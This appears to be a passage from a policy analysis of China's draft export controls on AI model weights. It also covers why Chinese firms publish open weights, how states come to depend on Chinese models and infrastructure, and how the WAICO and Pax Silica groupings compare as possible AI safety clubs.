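### Control over weights but not over services

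The commerce ministry distinguished between using a Chinese model and possessing it. The controls don't apply to a foreign company that sends requests to DeepSeek's servers, but they may apply if the company installs a restricted model on its own machines. If a Chinese company runs the same model abroad in its own cloud, the easier procedures can apply.

The draft gives the government a say over access that a Chinese company cannot cut off, while leaving revocable access alone. A state seeking independence would want the opposite. The draft also favours Chinese clouds abroad, although the American chip rule of November makes those harder to equip.

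The solar part of the draft follows similar reasoning. Companies could still export panels freely, but not some of the most advanced methods of making them. An AI model's answers, sent from a server, are like the panels, while its weights are more like the factory. Whoever holds the weights can produce as many answers as their chips allow and can use them to train other models.

The ministry told Global Times that the revision was routine and aimed at no particular country (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It also cited the need to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry was worried about systems that write and modify malware on their own and could threaten critical infrastructure. Chinese companies had reason to expect stricter controls,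 since officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

If the worry about misuse is sincere, the draft may help a safety club. Trager and colleagues hoped that the great powers would agree not to undercut one another by publishing dangerous models, but China had no obvious way to carry out such a promise until it proposed export licences. In September, the two governments also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. But a Chinese licence would guard against harm to China, and officials might refuse a harmless model for commercial reasons or approve a risky one that brought diplomatic benefits. The reported terms do not require independent testing before a developer publishes a model.

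### Licence terms and closed models

Companies can restrict access without a government order. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are free to download, but Sharma reports that the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may require payment, to sell access to the model.

A ministry that runs K3 on its own chips is probably not the target of this clause. A government without chips would be affected indirectly, through its cloud host. Moonshot has asked for up to 30 per cent of hosting revenue, and a host that gave up 30 per cent would have to raise its prices by about 43 per cent to earn the same amount. Moonshot cannot take back the files once they are published, but the clause lets it sue a large, law-abiding cloud company that uses them without an agreement. A government that relied on that company would then need to find another host.

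Alibaba's decision to keep its latest Qwen models closed could matter more, because developers base more adapted models on Qwen than on any other family. Existing Qwen weights remain available, so Sunbird AI and T-Bank can keep using them. AI Singapore has more to lose, because it distilled its newest model from a much larger open Qwen model. If Alibaba keeps its next large model closed, AI Singapore will have to keep distilling from the older one or find another developer's open model.

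### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Whether the closed releases are an exception depends on why companies publish weights. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, examine five explanations: low training costs, prestige, damage to American competitors, cheap capital, and demand for Chinese infrastructure. They think the practice is durable because it doesn't depend on any single motive. But some motives apply mainly to companies that are behind, or to models far from the frontier.

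Low cost is the simplest explanation for why Chinese companies give their models away, but it is unlikely to be the only one. DeepSeek spent only $294,000 on teaching its R1 model to reason, but that excludes the cost of the base model it started with. Kotasthane and colleagues also cite an estimate of around $200 million for a frontier open-weight model in 2026. Distillation lowers the cost, but it depends on answers from American models, whose owners are getting better at preventing it.

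A company that is behind can also hurt its competitors by giving away something close to what they sell. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in March 2024 that publishing the leading model would probably be irrational, and that laggards were the ones likely to publish. Moonshot is no longer far behind. Artificial Analysis scores Kimi K3.1 Pro above GPT-6 Astra on its general index, so by Yang's reasoning the case for publishing should be getting weaker. By August 2025 he had another reason to publish, which was that start-ups could build specialised products on Moonshot's models and become its customers. His example was a legal agent, and Harvey later built one on K3.

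Chinese companies can bear losses that would worry other companies, because provinces pay 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud costs of training some models and state banks supply cheap capital. This support produced a crowded market, with 820 language models on the government's register by early 2026. In that market, a company that charged for its weights would lose users to one that did not. But such competition tends to end, and Xinhua, the state news agency, already describes a shift from a hundred competing developers to five leading ones. The survivors will have less need to give their weights away.

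Selling cloud services looks like a longer-lasting motive. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, describes how model developers use open models to gain market share, then earn money from hosting and support. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, partly because developers who built on free Qwen models rented its servers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, adds that wide adoption helps improve the models, which leads to further adoption. But Alibaba can attract customers with good small open models and sell its best model only through its cloud, and its recent closed releases suggest it is trying this.

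China's leaders also value the prestige that open models bring. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 wiped about $1 trillion off technology shares. There is no evidence that the government planned it, but officials saw how warmly other countries received the model. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that open source earns his company respect and is more cultural than commercial. A founder who believes this may keep releasing open models when doing so is no longer profitable, as long as he controls the company and the government lets him.

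Kotasthane and colleagues reject the idea that Chinese companies publish weights because they lack the chips to serve foreign customers themselves. Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese developer and has published the most, while smaller companies have often tried to keep their models closed. This argument was strong when Alibaba published nearly everything, but it is weaker now that Alibaba is closing its best models and Moonshot, which has fewer chips, publishes a model that American clouds want to host. If chips become scarcer, licensing other companies to host its models may be the easiest way for a developer like Moonshot to earn money abroad.

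Chinese companies seem likely to keep releasing free small and medium-sized models, since these bring in customers and cost relatively little. The supply of near-frontier weights is less certain because it depends on a handful of companies that are close to having a better use for them than giving them away.

### When China might restrict more

Kotasthane and colleagues set out three conditions that would make restriction sensible for the Chinese government. The industry would have to shrink to between five and eight large companies, which officials could coordinate. Foreign users would have to depend so heavily on Chinese clouds that they would stay when free downloads ended. And free models from all countries would have to have pushed the prices of American closed models so low that further Chinese releases would achieve little.

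The first is under way, but the second is not close. Sunbird AI uses Qwen and Gemma side by side and can retrain in hours. The third has not happened either, because customers still pay a large premium for the best closed models. In August, Kotasthane and colleagues expected gradual restrictions to begin around late 2028. The government might delay open releases by six months, require a commercial licence for large models abroad, withhold the parts that let a model act as an agent, or reserve technical help for friendly countries.

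The October draft came ten weeks later, with size and capability thresholds much like those in the second of these measures. The forecast had expected legal restrictions later than this, but its timing may still prove right for actual releases, since large models were still coming out in November.

A six-month delay would put states that depend on these weights much further behind. In the earlier example of a single developer with a major release every six months, the average lag was five months. Holding each model back for another six months would raise the average to 11 months. Doubling the time between releases would raise it by less.

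China's leverage would depend on how soon others could replace its models. If that took 12 to 18 months, China would have real bargaining power over countries that had built on them. If it took a few months, developers would switch, and Alibaba would lose cloud customers to Amazon and Microsoft. On Raschka's index, the best American open model was 84 days behind the best Chinese one in early December, so by that measure the lag is now short. It might grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing, because American developers learn from Chinese papers and have less reason to publish weights when nobody else does.

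Even a small chance of Chinese restrictions affects the bargaining formula. In the earlier example, fear of an American cut-off lowered the ceiling on a club's demands from 95 to 75. If the state also lowers the value it places on its Chinese alternative from 45 to 35, because future releases may not come, the ceiling rises to 80 + 40 − 35 = 85. A state that distrusts both suppliers may therefore accept demands nearly as high as the 95 it would have accepted if it trusted both.

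### Dependence on what surrounds the weights

Sharma argues that people debating Chinese models pay too much attention to the weights. A country comes to depend on the next release, and on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers it needs to use the current one. She compares this with how Huawei and ZTE built telecom networks in poorer countries.

Her main example is Ethiopia. In 2006 ZTE offered it a national network with $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit and no demand that it open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition, owed money for more than a decade, and depended on the network. It eventually divided the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

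A ministry that starts with a free Chinese AI model may later buy Chinese hardware if engineers learn on Huawei's systems and the best free models run most easily on Chinese chips. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and it has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on the day it came out.

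So far this is mostly a prediction. Sharma herself says that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Malaysia endorsed a DeepSeek chatbot after disowning the Huawei servers, and Singapore and the UAE run their Qwen-based models on American hardware. Most states have used the free part of the Chinese offer without buying the rest. Downloaded model weights do not tie a state to a Chinese supplier the way Ethiopia's loan and base stations tied it to ZTE.

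Her point about the next release is stronger, and the October draft strengthens it further. Ethiopia could set one Chinese company against another. A state that relies on Chinese weights can do the same by switching from Qwen to Kimi, but only while Beijing lets both companies publish, and a licensing rule would apply to all Chinese companies at once.

### How fast downloaded weights lose value

Sharma concedes that nobody can take back a model that a state already has. Neither the October draft nor any later rule can remove copies already on foreign servers. Keeping a copy costs almost nothing, since K3's weights, at about 1.5 terabytes, fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government without the chips to run the largest models could store them now in case it gets the chips later.

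A downloaded model's performance doesn't change, but its value depends on what others are using. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model on 3 December 2026. If no better open model appeared and closed models kept improving, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind in December 2027 and 27 months behind in December 2028.

For many public services this would hardly matter. Luganda grammar does not change from year to year, so a translation model that satisfies a district office today should still do so in 2028, although someone will have to update it with new names and laws. Old weights also remain a good starting point for new work. The UAE built K2 Think on a Qwen model that was already a year old.

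A model that is no longer updated loses value in programming and research, because a country's companies compete with foreign companies that have newer tools. It loses value fastest in cyber defence, where attackers could have better models within months.

A state with a stored copy of an open-weight model can refuse a supplier's conditions for a long time if it mainly wants the model for translation and paperwork. If it wants to stay near the frontier, the copy gives it a few months to find another source.

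### The Shanghai organization and Pax Silica

China and the United States have each formed an international group that deals with AI. President Xi announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It is headquartered in the city and began with 29 countries. The American group, Pax Silica, was formed in December 2025 and focuses on supply chains. The UAE joined it in January 2026. As of June 2026, 35 countries supported a related Declaration on AI Opportunity.

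WAICO offers help with building AI skills and systems. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries, or about 170 per member if shared equally. That is far fewer than the 450,000 people Huawei has promised to train. As Kotasthane and colleagues describe it, WAICO's offer does not require countries to test models or license developers.

Pax Silica offers its members investment and a place in the supply chains of American technology companies. In return, they promise in a non-binding declaration to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, which in practice mainly means China. This security condition is like those the UAE accepted for its chips, and it would not stop a member from releasing its own dangerous model.

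Neither group is therefore the safety club that Trager and colleagues proposed. WAICO also lacks a way to exclude outsiders, since a country that stays out can download the same Chinese models as one that joins. The October draft could change that. In one scenario that Kotasthane and colleagues describe, China would give WAICO members help with fine-tuning, access to evaluations and a share of computing power. If the government also licensed exports of the largest models only to members, WAICO would become a real club, and China could ask members for something in return. But China would then lose much of its appeal as a supplier that attaches no conditions.

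Pax Silica has not stopped its members from using Chinese weights. Singapore, one of the first signatories, released another Qwen-based model five months after signing. The UAE still borrows from Chinese designs in its newest models. Some states also work with both the United States and China on AI policy. The UAE and India belong to both Pax Silica and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies in which China has proposed cooperation on open-source AI. Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to keep using models from several countries and avoid being locked into either the American or the Chinese system.

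One side would find it hard to bind states in this position with safety rules. If Pax Silica required independent testing of powerful models, India could rely more on Chinese partners who did not ask for it. A requirement that both groups adopted would be much harder to avoid, and it could be modest, such as a few weeks of testing before anyone publishes the weights of a model above an agreed level of cyber ability. China's draft already singles out malicious code and vulnerability discovery, so the two governments may find it easiest to start there.
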